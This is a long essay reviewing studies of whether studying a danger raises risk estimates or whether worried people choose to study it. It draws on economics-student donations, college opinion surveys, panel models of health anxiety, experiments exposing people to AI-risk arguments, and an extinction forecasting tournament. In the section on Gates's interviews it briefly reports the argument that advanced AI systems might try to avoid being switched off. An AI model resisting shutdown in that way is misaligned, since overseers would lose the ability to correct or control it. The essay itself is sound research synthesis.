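Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, describe an attitude that looks more like affect. Johansson observed and interviewed scientists for a year in Sweden and another in California, asking about materials engineered at the scale of single atoms and molecules. The scientists who developed these materials spoke of them with affection and played down the risks. Toxicologists who tested them emphasized their unpredictability and considered some potentially very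 dangerous. Both groups followed much the same safety rules in the laboratory.

Affection could make the developers less worried, but people also grow fond more easily of something that seems harmless. The developers and the toxicologists had also chosen different professions, and looking for danger is part of a toxicologist's job. Observing people in their laboratories can show that fondness and low estimates of risk go together, but not which came first.

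If fondness does come first, simply spending time with a technology might produce it. *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) describes research on "mere exposure," in which people come to like nonsense phrases, faces or Chinese characters after seeing them repeatedly. A review of more than 200 experiments found that this happens reliably. If it also happens with AI, engineers who use a system every day may come to like it and judge it safer, even if they learn nothing new about its dangers. This is speculative, since a powerful technology is not much like the things people were shown in these experiments.

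Feelings can also improve judgment. Slovic cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with brain damage that impaired their ability to feel but not their intelligence or memory. These patients made disastrous decisions in their own lives. Damasio concluded that feelings reflect what people have learned from experience and steer them away from bad choices. An engineer who feels uneasy about a design may be responding to dozens of past failures without being able to list them. Nobody has that kind of experience with human extinction, so a researcher's unease about it must come from something else, such as smaller accidents or the arguments.

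In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, engaged researchers gave higher estimates of extinction, but their median estimate for extremely good outcomes was also higher. If their extinction estimates were higher because they had come to dislike AI, they should have given lower estimates for extremely good outcomes. This counts against the simple explanation that study makes everyone dislike AI.

Feelings could still explain why engaged researchers as a group expect more of both extremes, if some of them love AI and others dread it. Testing this would require looking at individual answers. Feelings would be a less likely explanation if the same people gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and a more likely one if the group had split into optimists and pessimists.

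## Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can separate the effect of studying a risk from the tendency of worried people to study it by surveying the same people before they take up the subject and again afterward. This method can still go wrong because people drop out between surveys, news changes the minds of people who studied nothing, and some people have already read a good deal before the first survey.

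The clearest examples are studies of economics students, in which researchers also had to separate the effect of studying a subject from differences in who chooses to study it. These studies measure donations, not risk estimates, so they can't show how studying a danger affects people's view of it.

### Are economics students less generous because of their training?

Economics textbooks often assume that people act only in their own interest, and critics have accused economics courses of making students selfish. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, tested that accusation with records from the University of Zurich. Every semester, each student had to decide whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students between 1998 and 2001. Economics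 students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

New students made their first decision before attending any lectures. The table shows how often students gave to at least one fund at each stage.

| Stage | Economics students | Other students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 68.0% | 72.8% | 4.7 points |
| Basic stage (about two years, including the first decision) | 67.2% | 71.1% | 3.9 points |
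| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% | 13.9 points |
| Doctorate | 61.3% | 60.6% | −0.7 points |

Training in Zurich cannot have caused the gap at the first decision, which was about two-thirds the size of the overall 6.9-point gap.

The gap is much larger in the main stage, which could be an effect of training or of who gets in. Students have to pass an exam to enter that stage, and many fail, so perhaps those who pass were less generous to begin with. The gap also vanishes among doctoral students, who have had the most training, which is evidence against a training effect.

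Some evidence supports this. After the exam, economics students choose between business economics and political economics (roughly, business administration and economics proper). Of those who went on to business economics, 61% had given during the basic stage, compared with 67% of all economics students at that stage. In the main stage, 54% of business students gave. So about half of the gap between 67% and 54% existed before these students started their advanced courses.

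To account for the remaining differences between students, Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions with the same student's earlier ones. Students who were always stingy or always generous don't affect this comparison, so the result depends on the 7,129 who changed their decision at least once. Additional semesters of economics had no statistically significant effect on these students' decisions.

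However, the estimate is not very precise. Given its margin of error, four semesters of economics could have changed a typical student's chance of giving from 68% to anything between about 61% and 71%, so the data are consistent with either no effect of training or a moderate one.

In *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?* (2005), a shorter paper on the same records, Frey and Meier attribute the lower giving entirely to selection, and almost all of that selection effect to business students. Students who later chose political economics had given 73% of the time in the basic stage, slightly more often than students outside economics.

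Some students could have learned economics before the first measurement. Students from high schools that specialized in economics were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give than otherwise similar students. The schools may have changed them, or less generous teenagers may have chosen those schools. The gap at the first decision remained when Frey and Meier left these students out, so high-school economics does not explain it. Earlier learning would be harder to rule out in a study of AI risk, because people can read about the subject for years without leaving any record.

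### Training can affect the people who don't choose it

Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, ran a similar test at the University of Washington. When students registered for classes each quarter, the university asked if they wanted to give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for reasonable tuition and more financial aid. The data covered 8,743 students from 1999 to 2002. In a given quarter, about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors, according to *The Dismal Education* (Bauman, 2011). For Affordable Tuition Now, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

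Bauman and Rose knew when each student had taken economics, so they could compare donations before and after. Economics classes had no significant effect on how much economics majors gave, so Bauman and Rose attribute the majors' lower giving to selection. But students with other majors gave less after taking an economics class.

Training therefore narrowed the gap between economics majors and the more generous students in other majors, who would have given even more if they had taken no economics.

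Bauman suggests that economics majors may have "lost their innocence" in high school, or never had any to lose. The same could happen with a danger. The people who choose to study it might already be so worried that reading barely changes their estimates, while a compulsory course would alarm their calmer colleagues. The gap in estimates between people who study the danger and people who don't would then come almost entirely from selection, even though the arguments can change minds.

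Students may donate less for reasons other than selfishness. On Bauman's web page *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, readers objected that economics students might think the two groups seeking donations did more harm than good. Bauman quotes a passage from the paper acknowledging that training might reduce gifts to a group like WashPIRG by making students better informed rather than more selfish. Frey and Meier surveyed Zurich students and found that those in economics were more critical of the funds and further to the right politically. After Frey and Meier accounted for attitudes like these, economics students were more likely to give than other students. So the people who enrolled in economics may have differed from other students more in their opinions of the funds than in their generosity.

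In that survey, 73% of the students who replied said they gave, but official records show that 68% of all students did. Either some respondents exaggerated or generous students were more likely to respond. Nobody keeps official records of risk estimates, so studies of them must rely on what people choose to report.

A more recent study, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024), used games with real money. It tested 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics and the rest a nutrition course. At the start, the economics students had a much more favorable opinion of markets and were slightly less generous. Over the semester, both groups changed by similar amounts on almost every measure. But students usually take an introductory economics course before an intermediate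 one, so part of the difference at the start may have come from earlier training.

### Events that change everyone's mind

Giving barely changed in these studies. On other questions, students change their minds a great deal during college whatever they study.

*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) uses surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges, who answered once on arrival and again around graduation. Both times, 28,654 of them answered a question about whether addressing climate change should be a federal priority. The table shows how many agreed.

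| Field | On arrival | At graduation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 71.0% | 84.5% | +13.5 points |
| Engineering and math | 64.0% | 78.9% | +14.9 points |
| Social sciences | 72.4% | 81.7% | +9.3 points |
| Humanities and arts | 71.8% | 81.3% | +9.5 points |
| Business and economics | 60.4% | 71.7% | +11.3 points |
| Health and education | 62.3% | 67.6% | +5.3 points |

Support rose by 13.5 points among science students and by 11.3 points among business and economics students, who presumably learned much less about the climate in class. Studying science might therefore explain 2.2 points of the science students' rise. Researchers who followed only the science students might have credited the 13.5-point rise to what those students learned. The two groups were 10.6 points apart when they arrived and 12.8 points apart at graduation.

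Selection sometimes accounts for less of the difference. Engineering and math students were 3.6 points above business and economics students on arrival and 7.2 points above them at graduation, so half of the gap at graduation developed during college. The questions were also about policy, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how dangerous students think climate change is.

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer mainly studied political ideology, and found both selection and an effect of the field of study. Left-leaning students tended to choose the fields that moved students further left. Among students who were similar on arrival, those who studied economics or business were about 6 percentage points less likely than natural science students to call themselves liberal or far left at graduation, while those who studied social sciences or humanities were about 4 points more likely.

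Two students who start with the same views might later diverge whatever they study. To allow for this, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also matched students on the major they planned to take when they arrived. A study of AI risk could likewise ask newcomers whether they intend to study the subject. Among those who say yes, it could then compare people who go on to study it with people who don't.

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also looked at colleges that had suddenly added places in business and economics, for example after a donation. These expansions raised enrollment in those fields by about 4 percentage points and moved the average graduate politically to the right by 0.05 standard deviations. If the extra business and economics students accounted for all of that shift, they must have moved by about 1.25 standard deviations on average, more than five times what the main analysis implies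 for someone switching from social science to business. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer point out that an expansion may also affect students who don't switch majors, such as those who take a single business class. A study of a compulsory course on AI risk could have the same problem if students talked about the course to friends who weren't taking it.

Studies disagree on whether teachers' politics influence their students'. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that students moved further left in departments with more left-leaning faculty. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, used transcripts from one large public university and relied on chance variation in when instructors taught each course. They found that students chose instructors who shared their politics, but that instructors' politics did not affect students'. Their method is closer to random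 assignment, though they studied only one university. They too found that students became more liberal whatever their major.

### People who disappear between surveys

Only about 29% of the students the American colleges surveyed on arrival answered again at graduation. Studies can also lose many people over short gaps. In *Exploring developmental trajectory of cyberchondria over time*, Zheng, Kim and colleagues began a Chinese survey with 1,271 people in June 2021 and had 654 left by August.

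Losing people at random makes results less precise but does not bias them, so researchers usually check whether the people who left were similar at the start to those who stayed. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that, among students planning the same major, political views on arrival did not predict who would be missing at graduation.

That check can't detect people who left because their views had changed. Suppose 100 people begin a course on a danger, all estimating the risk at 10%. Half find the material unconvincing, lower their estimates to 4% and stop answering the organizers' emails. The other half raise theirs to 14%. The course has lowered the average estimate to 9%, but the follow-up survey will show a rise to 14%. The usual check would miss the problem because those who left and those who stayed had the same estimates at the start.

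### Worry and searching for information

Reading about a danger is often not a single decision like choosing a major. People read a little, become more or less worried, and then decide whether to read more. To study this, researchers measure both worry and reading several times and fit a *cross-lagged model*, which in its simplest form consists of two equations:

worry next month = a × worry now + b × searching now + error

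searching next month = c × searching now + d × worry now + error

If b is positive, people who search more now are more worried next month than equally worried people who search less, which looks like a learning effect. If d is positive, worried people go on to search more, which looks like entry selection.

A well-known flaw of the model is that it mixes lasting differences between people with changes within each person. Suppose half of a population is anxious and half is calm. In any month, an anxious person has a 75% chance of being very worried and, independently, a 75% chance of searching a lot. For a calm person, both chances are 25%. Searching has no effect on worry.

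Among people who are very worried this month, 90% of the heavy searchers are anxious by nature, compared with half of the light searchers. Of these heavy searchers, 70% will be very worried next month, compared with 50% of the light searchers. In the model, searching would predict later worry, but only because people who search a lot are more likely to be anxious by nature.

A newer version, the *random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, estimates each person's usual level of worry and searching, then tests whether searching more than usual leads that person to worry more than usual later. In the example, it would correctly find no effect. It needs at least three rounds of data, and temporary events can still bias its results. For instance, a parent's illness could make someone search more this month and worry more next month.

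### Health anxiety

Te Poel and colleagues (2016), in *The curious case of cyberchondria*, surveyed 5,322 people aged 16 to 93 four times, at two-month intervals. People with more health anxiety searched online for health information more often. There was some evidence that anxiety and searching each increased the other in people who did not have clinical levels of health anxiety at the start. Neither seemed to affect the other in people who started with clinical levels.

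Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova (2025), in *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents three times between June 2021 and June 2022 and analysed the results with the newer model. Among the third or so who were most anxious at the start, changes in searching did not predict later changes in anxiety, and changes in anxiety did not predict later changes in searching.

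Among those with medium anxiety, searching more than usual predicted higher anxiety six months later, with standardized effects of 0.16 and 0.18 in the two intervals. An effect of 0.16 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in searching went with a 0.16-standard-deviation increase in anxiety. Among those with low anxiety, the effect was 0.17 in the first interval. In both groups, higher anxiety predicted more searching only in the second interval. The link between adolescents' general levels of anxiety and searching was 0.52. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a single survey would mostly pick up lasting differences between people.

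Economics classes changed giving only among students who did not major in economics, and searching seems to raise anxiety only among people who were not already very anxious. Svestkova and colleagues mention a possible ceiling effect, in which people who are always anxious and always searching have little room to change. If that holds for AI risk, further reading would have the least effect on the people most drawn to the subject by worry.

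Health anxiety is a fear of illness, however, not an estimate of its probability.

### COVID-19 news

Bounoua, Goodling and Sadeh (2021), in *Cross-Lagged Analysis of COVID-19-Related Worry and Media Consumption*, asked 87 American adults each month for three months in the fall of 2020 how much time they spent worrying about the pandemic and following news about it. Those who worried more in the first month followed more news in the second, after the analysis accounted for how much they had followed before. Those who followed more news in the second month worried more in the third.

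Bounoua and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which worry leads people to the news and the news adds to their worry. But the model had four such paths, and only those two were statistically significant. News in the first month did not predict worry in the second, and worry in the second did not predict news in the third. With 87 people, which paths reached significance could easily be due to chance.

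They also used the older kind of model. To check whether anxious personalities explained the result, they added a measure of people's general tendency to worry, and the two paths remained. However, that tendency did not correlate significantly with worry about the pandemic in any month, so adjusting for it could hardly have changed the result. Some people may have had a lasting worry about COVID-19 in particular, which a general questionnaire would miss.

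Worry and news use both fell on average over the three months, so a study of only keen news followers might have made it seem that the news reduced worry.

*The Active Role of the Internet and Social Media Use* comes closer to measuring risk estimates, since participants reported how threatening they thought COVID-19 was. People who used the internet and social media more intensively later perceived a greater threat. But the researchers surveyed people only twice, too few times to separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

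### Comparing first-year and third-year students

Some studies seem to follow people over time but actually survey different people once. For *Evaluation of Knowledge and Risk Perception about Antibiotic Resistance* (2021), Duvauchelle, Causse and colleagues questioned 310 science students at the University of Nîmes in France, most of them in life sciences. On a scale of how risky they thought antibiotic resistance was, first-year students averaged 46.4 and third-year students averaged 49.9. The third-years were also less inclined to deny the problem.

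Two more years of biology could well have this effect. But students leaving the course could also produce it, as with the Korean radiation researchers, if the less worried students are more likely to fail or change course. Suppose that 40% of students leave before the third year, that those who leave average 41.3, and that nobody ever changes their mind. The first-years would then average 46.4 and the third-years 49.9, as in the survey. The leavers would have to score 8.6 points lower than those who stayed, which is a large difference but slightly less than one standard deviation of the first-years' scores. The two groups also entered university in different years and may have had different views on arrival.

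In the Zurich records, comparing students at different stages of training suggested that training had a large effect. The effect disappeared when Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions with that student's earlier ones. Duvauchelle and colleagues could make the same check by questioning their first-years again two years later.

### Following people into AI safety

A course or fellowship in AI safety could collect this kind of data by asking participants for their estimates before the first reading and again some years later. It would also have to follow the applicants it rejected and the participants who quit. The application form would be a poor place to ask, because applicants may think that the organizers prefer worried people. Many applicants will have already read a lot about AI risk, so researchers who relied on a first-day survey would mistake some of the effect of that reading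 for selection.

Starting with people who have only just entered AI research would avoid much of that problem. Some well-known researchers became alarmed long after entering the field. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, announced in May 2023 that he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In March 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he later turned to research on AI safety.

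Both men had spent decades developing neural networks before they arrived at their high estimates. Fear of AI did not lead them into AI research, so entry selection into that field cannot explain the estimates. But if new systems alarmed Bengio before he began to study the risk, his high estimate would count as entry selection in a survey of people who work on AI safety, even though new information rather than temperament would have led him to study it.

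Two famous cases also don't show how researchers' views in general were changing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had seen the same advances, publicly dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the share of AI researchers who gave a high probability to an extremely bad outcome fell from 2022 to 2023.

Hinton and Bengio attracted attention because they were warning about a technology they had helped to create. A researcher who slowly becomes less worried rarely makes the news. Suppose 40 senior researchers become much more worried and 60 become much less worried, and journalists report on a quarter of the first group but only one in 30 of the second. The public would hear about ten researchers who became more worried and two who became less worried, even though the second group was larger.

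## Experiments that expose people to arguments about a risk

If an experimenter randomly assigns some people to read about a risk and they later give different answers from the rest, the difference can't be explained by worried people choosing to read about it. But participants typically spend only a few minutes on a text they hadn't asked to read. Years of study might change people's answers a lot even if the text doesn't, and any change the text does produce may be gone within a week.

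### Nanotechnology

In the mid-2000s, surveys found that few Americans knew much about nanotechnology, but those who did mostly expected it to do more good than harm. Some researchers inferred that the public would come to support it as more people learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) calls this the "familiarity hypothesis."

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, describe an experiment on about 1,850 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as new treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and another on its possible risks, such as particles that are harmful to breathe and invisible devices that spy on people. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits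 on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

The people who read only the definition showed the same pattern as the earlier surveys. Among those who had previously heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Their average scores were 3.23 and 2.51. (A table in the working paper has these two averages the wrong way round, but a graph has them right.)

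Newcomers averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the two extra paragraphs. If learning had created the gap between 2.51 and 3.23, reading them should have raised the average at least part of the way. A small effect is still possible, because fewer than 300 newcomers can have read the paragraphs. If their answers varied as much as answers on a four-point scale usually do, the margin of error was about 0.12 points, or a sixth of the gap.

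People's views split even though the average did not change. Braman and colleagues had also measured whether people favored hierarchy or equality, and whether they put the individual or the community first. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists, who tend to play down environmental risks, to like nanotechnology more after reading about it, and egalitarian communitarians, who tend to distrust industry, to like it less.

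| Outlook | Read the definition only | Also read about risks and benefits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Both predictions were correct, but the differences were small. The statistical tests also covered only differences in the predicted direction, which makes it easier to reach significance.

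Kahan's later review, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, makes the split look much larger. It reports that 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians saw more benefit than risk without the information, and that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did with it. These figures are predictions from a statistical model, not shares of the people in the experiment. The egalitarian communitarians who read the paragraphs had an average score of 2.57. If only 23% of them had seen more benefit, their average could not have been higher than about 2.5, even if all of that 23% had chosen 4 and everyone else had chosen 2.

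The experiment doesn't explain why people who already knew about nanotechnology liked it so much. They also worried less than other people about nuclear power, genetically modified food, guns, pornography and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can't have made mad cow disease seem less dangerous, so something else probably made these people both less worried in general and more likely to have read about nanotechnology.

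Braman and colleagues think individualism was part of the explanation, but their own figures give this little support. Their model predicts that 18% of white individualists had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, against 15% of white communitarians. Among people who read only the definition, individualists also had a slightly lower opinion of nanotechnology than communitarians did (2.62 against 2.70). Sex is a more plausible explanation, since men were more likely to know about nanotechnology and had a higher opinion of it than women did (2.81 against 2.50). But a rough calculation suggests sex accounts for only about a tenth of the gap between 3.23 and 2.51.

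In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan gives the simpler explanation that technology enthusiasts tend to hear about new technologies first, which would be entry selection. Some of the gap could still come from learning, because people who had followed nanotechnology for years may have known much more than anyone could learn from two paragraphs.

Reporting only averages could hide a similar split in an experiment on AI risk. If half of a group of researchers raised their estimates from 5% to 8% after reading an article and the other half lowered theirs to 2%, the average would still be 5%.

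### Reading about AI risk

Field ran an experiment of this kind on AI experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated," before and after reading a passage that took less than five minutes. Survey software randomly gave each person one of four texts. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the case for worrying about advanced AI
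- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mainly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

The fourth, which served as the control, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI. It did not mention extinction.

The experts seemed slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the control article. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text. If people's answers typically vary by 0.8 points (a guess) when they answer the same question twice, a sample this small would probably miss an effect smaller than half a point on the five-point scale.

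Safety researchers and industry staff in the same survey were two points apart on whether the risks are overstated. So the experiment is good evidence that five minutes of reading does not move a typical industry engineer all the way to a typical safety researcher's view, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

The 24 people who didn't finish may also have differed from the rest. One person who did finish dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events," and others who felt that way may have quit the survey. Field suggests that the experts hardly changed their answers because they have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. It's also possible that many had heard the arguments before and so had no reason to change their answers.

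Members of the public changed their answers more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The *Bayes factor*, which measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for the lower opinion and 37 for the lower confidence.

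But when Hou and colleagues asked whether people might lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction, the results were inconclusive. Perhaps the articles made readers like AI less without convincing them that it could escape human control. The control questions also used different statements before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change if some statements were easier to agree with than others.

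The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's opinions of it, so Hou and colleagues randomly assigned another 718 people to read neutral articles about AI. They compared the answers that readers of the alarming articles gave before and after reading, but didn't compare those readers with the 718 people. Comparing the two groups would show whether reading any long article about AI, or just answering the questions twice, has a similar effect. The data are public, so anyone could make this comparison.

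*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with much larger samples (10,800 people in total) and much shorter texts. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

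None of these three studies asked for a probability, so they measured attitudes to AI rather than risk estimates.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked for probabilities but had no control group. At their Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might kill everyone. Kestin then questioned Soares for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

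Of the 89 attendees whose mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, 54 gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher answer afterward and six gave a lower one. People who said they had known less about the arguments beforehand tended to move more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
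| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all about the arguments.

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, who each lowered their estimates by about 20 points. This is very weak evidence of a pattern, but Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow counterarguments, such as the idea that language models could be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

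The size of the changes is also uncertain, because attendees chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, and a change from 41% to 59% would count as zero.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which could have produced some of the pattern in the table. People whose minds had just changed might decide that they had known little beforehand, while equally well-informed people who were not persuaded might say that they had heard all the arguments before. The people whose minds changed most would then report the least familiarity, even if prior knowledge made no difference to their response.

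Before the talk, there was no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates. If hearing the arguments raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points and the effect lasts, people who had already heard a great deal should have started well above the newcomers. Perhaps the effect wears off. Newcomers who spend an evening on this subject may already be unusually worried, or Soares may have made the case better than whatever the others had read. With only 15 people in the "a little" group, a real difference of 12 points could also have failed to reach significance.

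Without a control group, nobody can tell how much estimates would have risen if the audience had heard a different talk or had only answered the question twice. People asked before and after an event may also change their answers to appear open-minded. Braman and colleagues compared separate groups in their nanotechnology experiment partly to avoid this problem. Kestin and Soares could similarly have asked a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterward. Even then, some people might have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

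Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to an answer in the second. Some of them may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among all 129 people who answered the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, these 40 people would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points.

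Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book under discussion and the study. Soares is also president of MIRI, which tries to convince people that advanced AI is extremely dangerous. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and the paper discusses many of its own weaknesses. But it would be better for a researcher with no stake in whether the talk worked to repeat the study.

### Long conversations with AI researchers

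In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, so most had not sought out a discussion of AI risk. The interviews covered the arguments that very intelligent systems might not do what their designers intended and might try to avoid being switched off.

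Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers interviewed whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the others did, the share among all 97 was 25%. When Gates contacted interviewees again five or six months later, about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

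This is some evidence that a conversation can have effects that last for months. However, a "lasting effect" could be a large change in someone's estimate of the risk, up or down, or just a new interest in the subject. People may also have reported an effect out of politeness to the interviewer, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed.

Gates writes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that some people are much more sympathetic than others to arguments about AI safety. Gates also expects older, established researchers to be harder to convince, because they have more developed worldviews and need a real dialogue to fit new ideas into them. If so, Field's five-minute texts were a poor test of whether senior researchers can change their minds.

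### Persuasion and learning

Part of a learning effect may be learning in the everyday sense, where people respond to the quality of the evidence and arguments. The rest is persuasion, which a skilled advocate could have achieved just as well with a bad argument.

To distinguish learning from persuasion, an experimenter could write two versions of the same argument, one with a serious mistake in the reasoning. If the sound version raised estimates by 8 points and the flawed one raised them by 6, the quality of the argument mattered only slightly, and most of the effect was persuasion. If the flawed version had no effect, there would be much better reason to think that readers of the sound one had learned something.

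Another experiment could randomly assign people to read either the best case for the risk or the best case against it. If each text moved its readers' estimates 6 points toward its own conclusion, the effect of "studying the risk" would depend mainly on which text people read first. Structured debates between forecasters who disagree can be a better test, since each side can point out the other's mistakes.

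None of the AI studies described here varied the quality of the arguments. The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used had little room for arguments, though a reader might reasonably take a headline as a sign that some experts are worried. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that attendees updated their beliefs and didn't merely become more uncertain, but a good speaker could also make an audience more confident with a bad argument.

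The Harvard study gives the only figures for how much a person's probability might change. Newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points, but they started at around 50%, where the same evidence moves a probability by more points than it would from an AI researcher's estimate of 5%, so it is fairer to compare odds. Going from 50% to 62% multiplies the odds of a disaster by about 1.6, which would take someone from 5% to about 8%. For people who had already heard a great deal, the rise of 3 points would correspond to going from 5% to 5.6%.

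An increase from 5% to 8% would close most of the gap to the 9% median among engaged AI researchers. So learning could plausibly raise newcomers' estimates enough to explain most of the engagement gap, but only if the whole rise at Harvard came from what the audience heard, the rise lasted, and AI researchers respond as that audience did. The evidence on researchers is mixed. Field's experts hardly changed their views after five minutes of reading, while about half of Gates's interviewees reported some lasting change after a much longer conversation.

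## Forecasting tournaments: specialists against skilled forecasters

The experiments described so far gave people at most an evening or one long conversation to consider the arguments. A forecasting tournament can keep people working on a question for months, pay them for good answers, and have them argue with opponents who have read the same material. In the largest tournament on human extinction, specialists gave much higher estimates of the risk than skilled forecasters did, and months of argument barely changed either group's mind.

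### The tournament of 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects relevant to extinction, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

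Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. In later stages they joined teams, saw one another's forecasts, argued about them and revised their own. Each team wrote a summary of the main arguments for high and low estimates.

The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts for that year, so for questions about dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning.

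The table shows the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to below 5,000. "Specialists" are the experts on the risk in question. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the figures for pathogens (disease-causing organisms).

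| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

Specialists gave higher estimates than superforecasters on every question except the one about a catastrophe from natural pathogens. The gap in percentage points was largest for AI. But the ratios for extinction were similar, with the AI specialists' estimate about eight times the superforecasters' and the nuclear specialists' about seven times. So the disagreement about extinction from AI may come less from the arguments about AI than from a more general difference between specialists and superforecasters. For catastrophes, the ratio was much higher for AI, at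 almost six, than for nuclear weapons, at two.

The specialist samples were small. About 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists answered, and the table's specialist figures for pathogens come from only seven people.

### Do specialists worry most about their own subject?

Superforecasters gave low estimates for nearly everything, so comparing them with specialists can't show whether people worry more about a risk because they have studied it. A better test is to compare specialists in a subject with experts in other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* allows that comparison and includes a survey of college graduates who did not take part in the tournament.

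| Group | Number | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Nuclear extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
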